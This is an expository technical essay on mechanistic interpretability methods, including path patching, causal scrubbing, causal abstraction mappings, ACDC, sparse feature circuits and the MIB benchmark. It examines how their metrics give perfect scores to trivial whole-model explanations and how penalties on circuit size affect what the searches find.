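Better software may not solve the problem of scale. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study how the time needed to answer questions about circuits grows with network size. They analyse multi-layer perceptrons, treating single neurons as the parts of a circuit. Since transformers contain such networks, the results also bear on searches for neuron-level circuits in language models.

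One basic question is whether a network has a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the full network on one particular input. This problem is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is easy to check, but no known method can find one in time polynomial in the network's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete), because even checking a proposed circuit may require a search through all the inputs.

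Finding the smallest faithful circuit stays hard for shallow networks and for small circuits. Unless standard complexity assumptions are wrong, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one whose size is as close to the minimum as the user likes. Counting the faithful circuits is also intractable. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output is intractable too, so searching for blocking sets is also hard.

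Quasi-minimal circuits are the exception, at least for a single input, because binary search finds them efficiently. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this explains the mixed record of automated methods that remove one component at a time. Such methods are fast, so they are unlikely to be solving the hard problem, but they are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. These circuits can be useful for predicting or controlling a model because they have a known breaking point, but they can still contain a lot of padding.

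The results for subset-minimality are less complete. Finding a subset-minimal circuit below a given size is NP-complete for a single input. The paper leaves open whether finding one of any size is also hard in general, though the greedy algorithm finds one efficiently when the faithfulness test is monotonic and takes little compute.

Tests that take little compute usually cover only a sample of inputs, and their results may not hold for the rest. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies the related question of which parts of its input a system can do without. In one example, a digit classifier reads 16 blocks of an image. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve every decision on 510 test inputs, but 15 were necessary over all 4.3 billion possible inputs. The classifier was a decision tree, whose structure made it possible to establish this without trying every input. Simas proves that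 in general, even checking whether a single part can be removed is intractable (coNP-complete) if the system is given as a compact program instead of a full table of its decisions.

These results all concern the worst case, and trained networks might have structure that makes the problems easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also note that the NP-complete questions can be translated into logic problems that have good solvers. Researchers can therefore sometimes prove that a circuit is the smallest, as with some of the MNIST circuits.

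Anyone who claims to have found the smallest circuit should be able to prove that no smaller circuit passes the same test, either by exhaustive search or by a lower bound that the circuit meets. Exhaustive search is infeasible for most models. GPT-2 small, for example, has more than 10²⁷ possible circuits with fewer than 26 heads. Without a lower bound, a researcher can say only that a circuit is the smallest found so far, because a single smaller circuit that passes would refute the stronger claim.

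## Tests of a stated hypothesis by path patching and causal scrubbing

Researchers can rarely prove that a circuit is the smallest possible, but they can test a specific hypothesis about a network. Two methods from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, test and score such hypotheses. Path patching tests which routes through the network matter for a behaviour, and causal scrubbing also tests what each part computes. Both methods give a perfect score to the hypothesis that everything in the network matters.

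### Path patching

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) describes a behaviour by the paths from input to output that produce it. Paths are more specific than parts, because one attention head may matter only through its effect on another.

Their running example is a network with two layers, f0 and f1, each of which adds its output to a running total. Written out in full, the network computes

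output = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path. The test treats these as four separate copies and goes as follows:

1. The researcher lists the important paths. Suppose the hypothesis is that f1 ignores what f0 writes. The path through f0 and then f1 is then unimportant, and the other three are important.
2. The researcher picks a reference input r and another input c.
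3. Important paths receive r and the rest receive c, so the network computes f1(f0(c) + r) + f0(r) + r.
4. The researcher measures how far this output is from the network's ordinary output on r.

The average unexplained effect is the average distance over many pairs of inputs. The proportion explained is 1 minus the ratio of this average to the average distance when every path receives c.

If the hypothesis lists all the paths, every copy of x is r and the network runs as usual. The unexplained effect is then zero and the proportion explained is 100% for any network and any dataset, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note is true by definition. They handle size informally, preferring the hypothesis with the lower unexplained effect when two have the same number of paths. This rule doesn't help when the larger hypothesis scores slightly better. Requiring an unexplained effect of exactly zero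 would make the problem worse, since they found that researchers must then count nearly every node as important or severely restrict the data.

Their main experiment studied induction, in which a language model that has seen "Nathan" completes a later "N" with "athan". In the simplest account, one attention head records at each token which token came before it, and an induction head uses these records to find what followed the current token last time. In a small two-layer model, the paths in this account explained 28.2% of the effect. Adding paths in stages raised the figure to 48.6%, 55.2% and then 73.5%. The researchers had independent reasons for the additions. For instance, the remaining errors suggested that one induction head also repeats earlier tokens regardless of context. Without such reasons, the higher score would be weak evidence for the expanded account, because adding random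 paths might also have raised it.

High scores are more informative when the set is small. For prompts like "The organization estimates that 50-", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a larger number, eight of the 144 attention heads were enough to explain 98.0%. But this doesn't show that the other 136 heads do nothing.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain why with the example of a majority vote. Suppose five identical parts each answer a yes-or-no question and the network outputs the majority answer. A hypothesis that includes any three of them explains 100%, because those three outvote the other two. There are ten such sets of three, and each omits two parts that contribute as much as the three it includes. A hypothesis that includes only two parts explains nothing, because the other three decide every vote. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion would expose the omission in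 a set of three. If one of the three parts also receives the other input, the remaining two can be outvoted three to two, while in the full model the remaining four still win.

A similar thing happens when several correlated signals feed into a function that levels off, such as a sigmoid. A few strong signals push it close to its limit, and the rest appear to add almost nothing. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore advise reading the score as a measure of sufficiency only. Adding unnecessary parts to a hypothesis doesn't lower the score, and neither does leaving out parts that matter when others are redundant with them.

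### Causal scrubbing

Path patching is a special case of causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and seven colleagues introduced in December 2022. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* defines a hypothesis as a graph of the network, a simpler graph that serves as its interpretation, and a mapping from each node of the interpretation to a node of the network.

In one example, the input is a list of three numbers. Under the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D outputs true if either check succeeds. The third number and another part, C, are irrelevant. If the hypothesis is right, A must give equivalent outputs on (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so replacing A's output on one input with its output on the other should not worsen the model's performance.

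The method makes as many such swaps as the hypothesis permits, working backwards from the output. Starting from (5, 6, 7), where D should be true, it picks another input where D should be true, such as (8, 0, 4). On that input, A should be true and B false. It then picks another input for A, whose first number is greater than 3, and another for B, whose second number is 3 or less. Signals from parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis come from random inputs. The network then runs on this mix of signals, and its average loss (a measure of error) should stay about the same if the hypothesis is correct.

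The usual score is

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model) × 100%

L_model is the model's ordinary loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after the swaps, and L_random is the loss when the researcher shuffles the correct answers among the inputs. The score can be negative or exceed 100%.

Redwood Research tested three claims about a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The first claim was about which three heads inform the output and what each one checks. The second and third were about how those heads get their information. Testing the first two claims together recovered 88% of the loss, the first and third 84%, and all three 72%. The score fell as the hypothesis became more specific because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, so a researcher could raise the score by claiming less.

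The percentages are also less impressive than they look. The 72% corresponds to a loss of 1.22, which implies a shuffled loss of about 4.4. Only 26% of the sequences were balanced, and a classifier that ignores its input and always predicts a 26% chance of balance has a loss of 0.573, or about 87% on the same scale. Redwood's researchers conceded that they should probably have reported this comparison, but thought the 72% was still meaningful. The scrubbed model makes very confident predictions, so its mistakes add a lot to the loss, and they expected that rescaling its confidence would bring the loss well below the constant classifier's.

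### A hypothesis that permits no swaps

The whole-model explanation does better than any of these. Its interpretation is an exact copy of the network, with each node representing the exact output of the matching part. Two inputs then count as equivalent for a part only if its output is identical on both, so every swap replaces a value with the same value. No part is treated as irrelevant, so no values are taken from random inputs. Each part therefore receives the same signals as in the original network, L_scrubbed equals L_model, and the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. The same holds for a network with random weights, provided that its loss differs from the shuffled loss.

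Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that, in one sense, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, since they have its weights and can compute everything it does. The copy restates those facts accurately but doesn't help anyone understand the network better.

A hypothesis that names every part can still fall short of a perfect score. For example, it might describe A only as checking whether the first number is greater than 3. The experiment could then refute it by showing that A's outputs on 5 and 8 are not interchangeable. The experiment can't test a hypothesis that describes the parts so finely that no two inputs count as alike.

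A claim can accidentally pass causal scrubbing without being tested. The method permits a swap only when the two values are exactly equal. If a researcher thinks a part encodes a continuous quantity, the dataset may contain no other input with the same value, so the part keeps its original signal. Redwood Research experimented with a version that allows approximate matches, but reported unsolved conceptual problems, such as how to combine two hypotheses.

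A hypothesis at the opposite extreme, with a single box, also passes the test. Researchers may rewrite the network's graph in any form that gives the same results on every input in the dataset. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* acknowledges that this permits a lookup table, which lists the result for each input and has no internal steps to test. If the model's loss is zero on every input, a graph that always outputs zero is also a valid rewrite. Redwood's researchers regard the method as a check on whether an interpretation is faithful, and leave it to others to decide whether the interpretation is worth having.

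### Hubinger's objection and Redwood's reply

That division of labour fails if a good score is meant to prove understanding. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed safety standards that would require developers to show that they understand their models, and considered causal scrubbing as a possible test. His main objection was that it guarantees that an explanation is sufficient but not that it is necessary. As he understood the method, a developer could pass by claiming that the entire model is relevant to every behaviour.

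A reply on behalf of Redwood Research described experiments that used gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, to search for explanations under two further requirements. The search penalized explanations for size, measured by the number of dimensions they used in the residual stream, the transformer's running list of numbers for each token. Explanations also had to be robust against an adversary that tries to change the scrubbed model's predictions by restoring parts that are unimportant according to the explanation. The reply gave no results and acknowledged that the approach would not address every concern.

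Only the size penalty counts against the whole-model explanation, which uses every dimension and so receives the maximum penalty. The penalty also discourages padding, but like any limit on size, it counts against spread-out mechanisms too. Researchers have to decide how much accuracy an extra dimension must add to justify including it, as they do in automated circuit searches. The penalty also depends only on the number of dimensions, not on what the explanation says about them, so a dimension that encodes "the first number is greater than 3" adds as much to the penalty as one whose exact value matters for reasons nobody can state.

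If the explanation already includes everything, the adversary has nothing to restore, so the whole model passes this test perfectly. The adversary can catch omissions that make an explanation look better than it is. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers lower the score of the correct name, and a hypothesis that leaves them out may overstate how well the rest of the circuit works. Restoring them would reveal this. But the test can miss the omission of redundant parts. In the majority vote, if a hypothesis names three of the five parts, restoring either of the other two never changes the result. Parameter decomposition later used a stricter form of adversarial ablation in training.

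Redwood's appendix had already proposed an adversary who adds structure to a hypothesis, so that a swap is allowed only if both the original hypothesis and the addition permit it. If an addition changes the score considerably, the original left out something important. No addition can change the score of the whole-model explanation, because it already permits no real swaps. The researchers hadn't worked out how to reward specific explanations, but they suggested a budget for how much a hypothesis may reduce entropy, which here measures how freely the test can mix inputs. Such a budget could rule out the whole-model explanation, which allows no mixing.

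Buck Shlegeris, who co-authored causal scrubbing, later wrote that the project's core contribution was its negative results, which led Redwood to give up interpretability research a few months afterwards. He still considered the metric by far the most reasonable one available. He thought one reason other researchers hadn't adopted it was that it makes their explanations look bad, as they deserved. Giving low scores to specific hypotheses may be the method's strength, but it also gives a perfect score to an empty one. This is a serious weakness, because a developer under pressure to pass would have an incentive to be vague.

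### False hypotheses that pass

A hypothesis can also pass when it is wrong. Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested causal scrubbing on small artificial graphs whose workings they knew. The method did well on a graph that adds four digits in a certain order. They tried all 24 orderings as hypotheses, and the more intermediate sums a hypothesis got wrong, the higher its loss. The correct ordering had a loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for random labels.

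Three other cases gave misleading results:

| What the graph does | Hypothesis | Loss of the graph | Loss with random labels | Loss after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a yes-or-no question about two digits in several steps | Does the same in one step | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Returns the first of two bits, though the correct answer is their XOR | Returns the second bit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
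| Adds several numbers and then adds 2 by mistake | Ignores the last number | 2.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

In the first case, the hypothesis and the graph are extensionally equal, meaning they give the same output for every input. Quicksort and mergesort, for example, are extensionally equal although they sort in different ways. If a hypothesis treats sorting as a single node, causal scrubbing can confirm that the network sorts but not how. As a commenter pointed out, the test can tell the two algorithms apart if the hypothesis gives the steps of quicksort separate nodes. But the researcher has to choose to add this detail, and adding detail usually lowers the score.

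The other two cases involve cancellation, where the swaps improve some answers and worsen others by the same amount on average. In the third, the last number is always −1 or +1. Replacing it at random leaves it unchanged half the time, and the error stays at 2. In a quarter of cases the swap corrects the graph's mistake and the error falls to 0, and in another quarter the error rises to 4. The average is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. (Scheurer and colleagues give the same figure for the second case, but there the formula divides by zero, because the graph does no better than random labels.)

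Comparing losses input by input shows that the third hypothesis is wrong, since the loss changes by 2 in half the cases. Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at individual inputs, and report that Redwood's researchers had started doing so. The average unexplained effect in path patching keeps differences from cancelling out when it averages their sizes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that differences can still cancel out in Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score, because it compares two averages.

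Some commenters wanted to compare the outputs themselves, arguing that if a swap changes the model's behaviour, the hypothesis has missed something, even if the average loss is the same. Someone defended using the average, replying that an explanation of why a model performs well shouldn't also have to explain its random noise. The commenter who had raised the point answered that a mechanism that makes no difference on one dataset may be crucial on another. For safety, this argument seems stronger, because an auditor cares most about unfamiliar situations.

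Shlegeris responded that a false hypothesis can make true predictions, and that he regretted presenting causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses. He preferred to call it a way to compute one strong prediction from a hypothesis, which researchers can then check. He also suggested choosing the permitted swaps that make the hypothesis look worst. Scheurer and colleagues agreed that this would avoid their main counterexamples. The change wouldn't affect the whole-model explanation, because its best and worst permitted swaps are the same.

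In an example from Redwood's appendix, a false hypothesis makes a model appear to perform better than it does. The model is asked for a bit that it cannot compute. In easy rounds a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the model guesses. In hard rounds a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20, so it answers "I don't know" and scores 0. Its average is 0.25 points per round. The false hypothesis is that the model guesses in easy rounds and outputs the correct bit in hard ones. Under this hypothesis, causal scrubbing treats a hard round as equivalent to any easy round in which the model guessed the bit that is correct in the hard one. Half the time, it replaces "I don't know" with that guess, which earns 10 points. The average rises to about 2.6 because the hypothesis supplies correct answers that the model cannot compute.

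### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Causal abstraction can have a similar problem, because a flexible mapping between the network and an algorithm can supply information that the network lacks. Researchers who allow only linear mappings may miss information that the network encodes in other ways, but if they allow any mapping, the test becomes meaningless. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

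In their experiments, the mapping φ rewrites the network's state as a list of numbers and reserves one block of them for a value in the algorithm. To swap that value between two inputs, the researcher copies the block from one run into the other, converts the list back with φ⁻¹, and runs the rest of the network. The score is how often the algorithm correctly predicts the network's answer.

Their theorem makes the two assumptions about internal states from the first section. It also assumes that the network solves the task, that the network has enough structure to match the order of the algorithm's steps, and that the set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of texts is.

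A simplified version of the construction shows how little the network contributes. Let φ rewrite each state as a pair (v, i), where v is the algorithm's intermediate value and i identifies the input. Replacing v with the value v′ from another run gives the pair (v′, i). If v′ differs from v, no real input produces this pair, so φ⁻¹ can map it to any unused state, including one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. If v′ equals v, the state is unchanged, and the network gives its usual answer, which is correct because the network solves the task.

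The randomly initialised Pythia models from the first section don't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them, yet trained mappings matched them to the algorithm perfectly. Sutter and colleagues found a similar result in a small network with three layers of 16 neurons, using a task that asks whether the items match in both of two pairs or in neither. Their most flexible mapping scored over 80% even when the network's weights were random. In the trained network, linear mappings did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, but this difference disappeared with non-linear mappings, so it may not show where the network does each step. One algorithm, which copies the first item, stayed near 50% with every mapping. Further experiments suggested that the mapping was too small, since the network's state did contain the item.

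Limiting the size of the circuit doesn't prevent this, because a flexible mapping can work through a few dimensions. The mapping itself has to be restricted, usually by allowing only linear ones. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a non-linear mapping scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model could do the task, while the linear mapping's score rose roughly as the model improved. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to take this as evidence for linear representations, but said they couldn't justify the inference formally. The linear mapping also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may have been learning part of the task too.

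Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a pretrained large language model encodes a causal variable non-linearly, though researchers have found such encodings in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. This makes linearity a reasonable default for language models, but *Parasite Features* showed that linear mappings can find spurious pathways too. In that paper, Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that the most restrictive linear mappings, which only rotate the state, fail on tasks that need more flexibility, while less restrictive ones are more likely to find pathways that don't exist. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also limits how much a linear mapping can stretch the state, but notes that several mappings can still fit the same pair of models. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that exact agreement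 under interventions doesn't reveal where the network represents a variable. Locating the variables requires each one to have its own separate block of the network.

Another option is to accept flexible mappings but penalize their complexity. Researchers had the same debate about probes, which are small models trained to read information out of a network, and proposed several ways to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity. Sutter and colleagues say that debate was never resolved, and they know of no principled way to balance accuracy and complexity for mappings either.

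Testing on unfamiliar material looks more promising. In the main experiment on names, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the mapping scored low. Much of its success therefore seems to have come from memorising names, which weakens their result for random networks. Researchers could also use unfamiliar names as an easy check, since a mapping that captures a real algorithm for choosing between two names should work for any names the model can handle. They would first need to confirm that genuine mappings pass the check.

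## Automated searches that trade circuit size against faithfulness

Path patching and causal scrubbing score a hypothesis that a researcher has already proposed, while automated searches also find the hypothesis. These searches usually start from the whole network, which is perfectly faithful, so a search for faithfulness alone could stop before removing anything. The common methods therefore penalize circuit size in some way, and the user sets the strength of the penalty.

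The made-up network from the first section illustrates the effect of that decision. Its parts A to E add 2.5, 1.0, 0.2, −0.1 and 0 to the logit difference. Suppose a search minimises the gap between the circuit's score and the full network's 3.6, plus a fixed penalty for each part in the circuit.

| Price per part | Circuit with the lowest total |
|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C and D, with or without E |
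| Between 0 and 0.05 | A, B, C, D |
| Between 0.05 and 1 | A, B |
| Between 1 and 2.5 | A |
| Above 2.5 | No parts |

With no size penalty, the whole network ties for the best score. Any positive penalty excludes E, but how many of the other components remain depends on the size of the penalty. Here the circuit made up of A and B scores best over a wide range of penalties, which is a reason to trust that result. Real networks have many components with small effects, so the selected circuit tends to change with the penalty.

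### Three ways to charge for size

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which removes edges, the connections between parts, one at a time. It works backwards from the output and compares the circuit's predictions with the full model's by their KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The divergence is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. If H is the circuit so far and M is the full model, ACDC permanently removes an edge e when

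D(M ‖ H without e) − D(M ‖ H) < τ

The threshold τ is the price of an edge. An edge stays only if removing it would raise the divergence by at least τ.

If τ is zero, ACDC returns the whole model, including edges that do nothing. The search begins with H = M, where the divergence is zero, and no removal can make it negative, so the removal condition never holds. Conmy and colleagues define τ as positive, which avoids this. In two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC with zero ablation recovered the exact circuit at any positive threshold.

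ACDC's results on GPT-2 small are mixed. On prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should complete with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. On the indirect object task, it recovered the negative name movers only at very small thresholds, so a threshold high enough to exclude unnecessary edges also excludes real parts of the mechanism. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference instead of the KL divergence, ACDC missed these heads altogether, because they lower the correct name's score and removing them looks like an improvement.

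ACDC has to run the network again for every edge it tests. Attribution patching is much faster because it estimates the effects of all the parts from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes gradients. The quantity it estimates is a part's indirect effect, the change in a score m when the part's value a switches from its value on the original input to its value on another:

effect ≈ (gradient of m with respect to a) × (a on the other input − a on the original)

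The user then keeps the parts whose estimated effect exceeds a cut-off in absolute value. A cut-off of zero keeps every part with a nonzero estimated effect, which in a real network is nearly all of them. Some versions instead keep a fixed percentage of the highest-ranked parts, and keeping 100% gives the whole model.

The gradient can badly misjudge a part whose effect has levelled off. Suppose m equals a until a reaches 1, then stays at 1, and a falls from 3 to 0. The true effect is −1, but the gradient at a = 3 is zero, so the estimate is also zero and any positive cut-off discards the part. Averaging the gradient at several points between the two values takes more computation but reduces this error. With ten evenly spaced points from 0 to 2.7, four lie below the limit, so the estimate is 0.4 × (−3) = −1.2, which is close enough to the true effect to keep the part.

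Better gradients don't solve the problem of redundancy. In the model with two identical chains, removing any single part has no effect, so a threshold on individual effects would discard both chains and return an empty circuit. Removing parts one after another, as ACDC does with edges, would keep one chain.

Edge pruning considers all the edges together. It gives each edge a mask between 0 (ablated) and 1 (kept) and uses gradient descent to adjust the masks. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, describe the usual objective for this family of methods as a combination of two terms, which amounts to minimising

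D(M ‖ C) + λ × (sum of the masks)

With λ = 0, the whole model has the lowest possible value, zero, so another circuit could at best tie with it. As with the other two methods, only a number that the user picks rules out the whole model as an explanation.

### Sparse feature circuits

All three methods can work with any kind of part. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, wanted parts that people could understand, so they used learned features instead of heads or neurons. Their features come from sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a vector of internal activity as a sum of a few features. For a vector x,

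x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a feature's direction, fᵢ(x) is its strength on this input, and b is a constant. Most of the strengths are zero. The last term, ε(x), is the error, the part the features do not reproduce.

The method treats each feature and each error vector as a node in the network's graph, with separate nodes for each token position. It estimates every node's indirect effect, averaging the gradient at ten points, and keeps the nodes whose average effect exceeds a threshold. It also keeps the edges whose average effect exceeds a second threshold.

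Marks and colleagues tested the method on subject–verb agreement, with inputs such as "The athlete that the managers like". They used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. With m as the average score and everything outside a circuit mean-ablated, they define

faithfulness of C = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Faithfulness is 0 for the empty circuit and 1 for the whole model. Completeness is the faithfulness of the complement, M \ C, and its ideal value is 0. Like van Breda and Acar's version of completeness, this tests collective necessity. The whole model gets a perfect score on both measures when it is used as the explanation, because its complement is the empty circuit.

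The argument for the method therefore depends on how few nodes it needs. About 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia's performance and about 500 for most of Gemma's. When the researchers used neurons as the parts, they needed around 1,500 and 50,000 to explain half. Removing a few nodes from the feature circuits was enough to eliminate the behaviour, while the same effect took hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. (Researchers still disagree about neurons, as the title of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) makes clear.)

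Even 100 nodes were too many to study by hand. For a case study of agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues chose a threshold that gave a small circuit with a faithfulness above 0.2. The Pythia circuit had 86 nodes and the Gemma circuit 223, each with a faithfulness of 0.21, so the circuits that people read and labelled accounted for about a fifth of the behaviour. The researchers chose the threshold based on how much annotation they could manage, which is sensible but unrelated to where the mechanism ends.

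A second experiment gives better evidence that the features are the right ones. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. They found a circuit of 67 features in the Pythia classifier, read through them, and ablated the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and its agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Ablating 55 random features had almost no effect. The whole model could not serve as the explanation here, because nobody could read through the hundreds of thousands of features in Pythia's autoencoders.

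### What an error node can hide

A feature node holds one number, but an error node holds an entire vector, and both count as one node. A circuit can therefore look small while containing unexplained computation.

In the extreme case, the autoencoders learn nothing and reconstruct every signal as zero, so the error terms are the original signals. Pythia-70M has six layers, and Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of each layer, plus one for the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens), which makes 19. On a sentence of six tokens, a circuit made only of error nodes would have 19 × 6 = 114 nodes. It would be equivalent to the whole model and therefore perfectly faithful, yet it would have about as few nodes as the real circuits.

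In a 2024 version of the paper, Marks and colleagues reported that the actual errors were much smaller, at 1–15% of the variance in the signals. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream still severely reduced the model's performance, and even large circuits could no longer match the full model. Removing the errors for attention and MLP layers did less damage. In the case study, they could not interpret the error nodes directly and labelled them by their position or by the features around them.

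Leaving the errors out of the graph would have hidden the problem. Marks and colleagues plotted results with and without error nodes and warned against comparing error nodes with neurons one for one. In their most useful check, they ablated a few features while keeping every error node in place. The behaviour still disappeared, so the errors could not produce it alone. The errors may still be essential to the behaviour, and a count of nodes does not show how much they contribute. Counting bits instead of nodes would at least make a full vector count for more than a single number.

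The attribution graphs that Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025 handle errors in a similar way. Their features belong to a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLP layers. Each feature can write to several later layers. For each prompt, error nodes supply the difference between the imitation and the real MLP outputs, so the graph reproduces the model's answer exactly. Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so the computation can't be traced back past them. The method also copies the attention patterns from the original run without explaining them, a gap that *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* criticises.

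Pruning then removes nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output, and the user decides how much of the total influence to keep. Keeping all of it returns the full graph. The Anthropic researchers also measure what share of the influence passes through features rather than error nodes. A graph scores poorly if most of its influence passes through error nodes, a problem that neither faithfulness nor a node count would reveal. The measure doesn't penalize padding, because adding a feature with no influence leaves the score unchanged.

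A fixed budget is a cruder way to limit size. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) pruned transcoder features to between 50 and 800 per prompt, and focused on budgets up to 200 because larger circuits are hard for people to understand. On the indirect object task, their best method had a faithfulness of 0.30 with 50 features and 0.43 with 200 in Llama-3.2-1B. For Gemma-2-2B the figures were 0.34 and 0.55. These budgets prevent the method from returning the whole model, but the circuits it returns fail to capture about half of the behaviour or more. The budget applies to each prompt separately, so the set of features used across a whole dataset can be much larger than the budget.

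Chen and colleagues also found that some features look weak alone but matter in combination. They measured this interaction as the effect of restoring two features together minus the sum of their separate effects. Giving such features extra weight helped most when the circuit size limit was smallest.

### Scoring a whole curve of sizes

If the user's setting determines the size of a circuit, comparing two methods at one setting can be misleading. MIB avoids this by testing each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network's edges. At each size, the method has to supply a circuit no larger than the limit. Mueller and colleagues plot faithfulness against size, using the same formula as Marks and colleagues but with signals from a contrasting input in place of averages, and compute two areas:

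- CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve, so higher is better.
- CMD (circuit–model distance) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, so 0 is best.

A method that always returns the whole model does badly on this test. It returns no circuit at any size below 100%, so it is scored there as the empty circuit, with a faithfulness of 0. The benchmark's nine smaller sizes run up to 50%, and it joins its measurements with straight lines. The distance is therefore 1 up to a size of 50% and then falls to 0 at 100%, which gives a CMD of about 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Random rankings of the edges scored between 0.68 and 0.75, so by this measure returning the whole model is no better than ranking edges at random. The best methods scored 0.02 or 0.03 on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small.

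The benchmark also makes it harder to hide a circuit's size by using larger parts. A node counts as all its outgoing edges, and one of its dimensions counts as the corresponding fraction of them. Treating the whole model as a single unit would therefore not reduce the measured size, and an error node would count as much as the component whose output it completes. Attribution patching scored 0.38 on nodes and 0.03 on edges in the same task. Mueller and colleagues think this is because each node includes so many edges.

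But CMD penalizes moderate padding only slightly. Because the size axis runs evenly from 0 to 100%, circuits with under a tenth of the edges make up only a tenth of the area. A method that explains nothing with 0.5% of the edges and everything with 1% has a CMD of about 0.01, while one that explains nothing with 5% and everything with 10% has a CMD of about 0.07. In GPT-2 small, that is the difference between a circuit of about 320 edges and one of about 3,200, which matters far more to anyone trying to understand the circuit than the small gap in CMD would indicate. A logarithmic size axis, on which each doubling counts equally, would separate the two methods better.

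CPR has a different problem, because a circuit can outperform the model it is supposed to explain. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on MIB, in which the best entry on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small had a CPR of 2.43. On average, its circuits favored the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model did. Mueller and colleagues intend CPR for finding the parts of a model that help with a task. They recommend CMD for explaining everything the model does, including the effects of parts that hurt its performance.

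Even CMD can penalise a method for correctly identifying strong negative parts. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that such a method will include these parts in its small circuits, which lowers their faithfulness. The positive parts that balance them may be added only in larger circuits. More accurate effect estimates don't guarantee a better circuit either. Measuring every edge's effect exactly gave a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, another small language model. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples, but also that the effects of single edges may not predict what happens when many are ablated together.

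### Networks trained to have small circuits

A large circuit may mean that the search failed or that the network spreads its computation over many parts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by researchers at OpenAI, addresses the second possibility by training networks with few connections. After every training step, the procedure sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remains, so each neuron has only a few input and output connections.

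The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% on the right answer. The search trains a mask over the nodes to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept, then adjusts the number of nodes until the circuit just meets the target. They replaced each node outside the circuit with its average activation over the training data.

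The search removes nodes for as long as the circuit can still meet a target loss, which rules out the whole model as an explanation even though it may well meet the target. A stricter target gives a larger circuit, and the paper reports that adding edges can make a circuit as accurate as desired. The researchers applied the same procedure, over a range of targets, to the sparse model and to an ordinary dense model with a similar loss on its training data. At any given target, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Because the targets were the same for both models, the choice of target can't explain the difference.

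The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, which makes it about as far from a whole-model explanation as any circuit found so far. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

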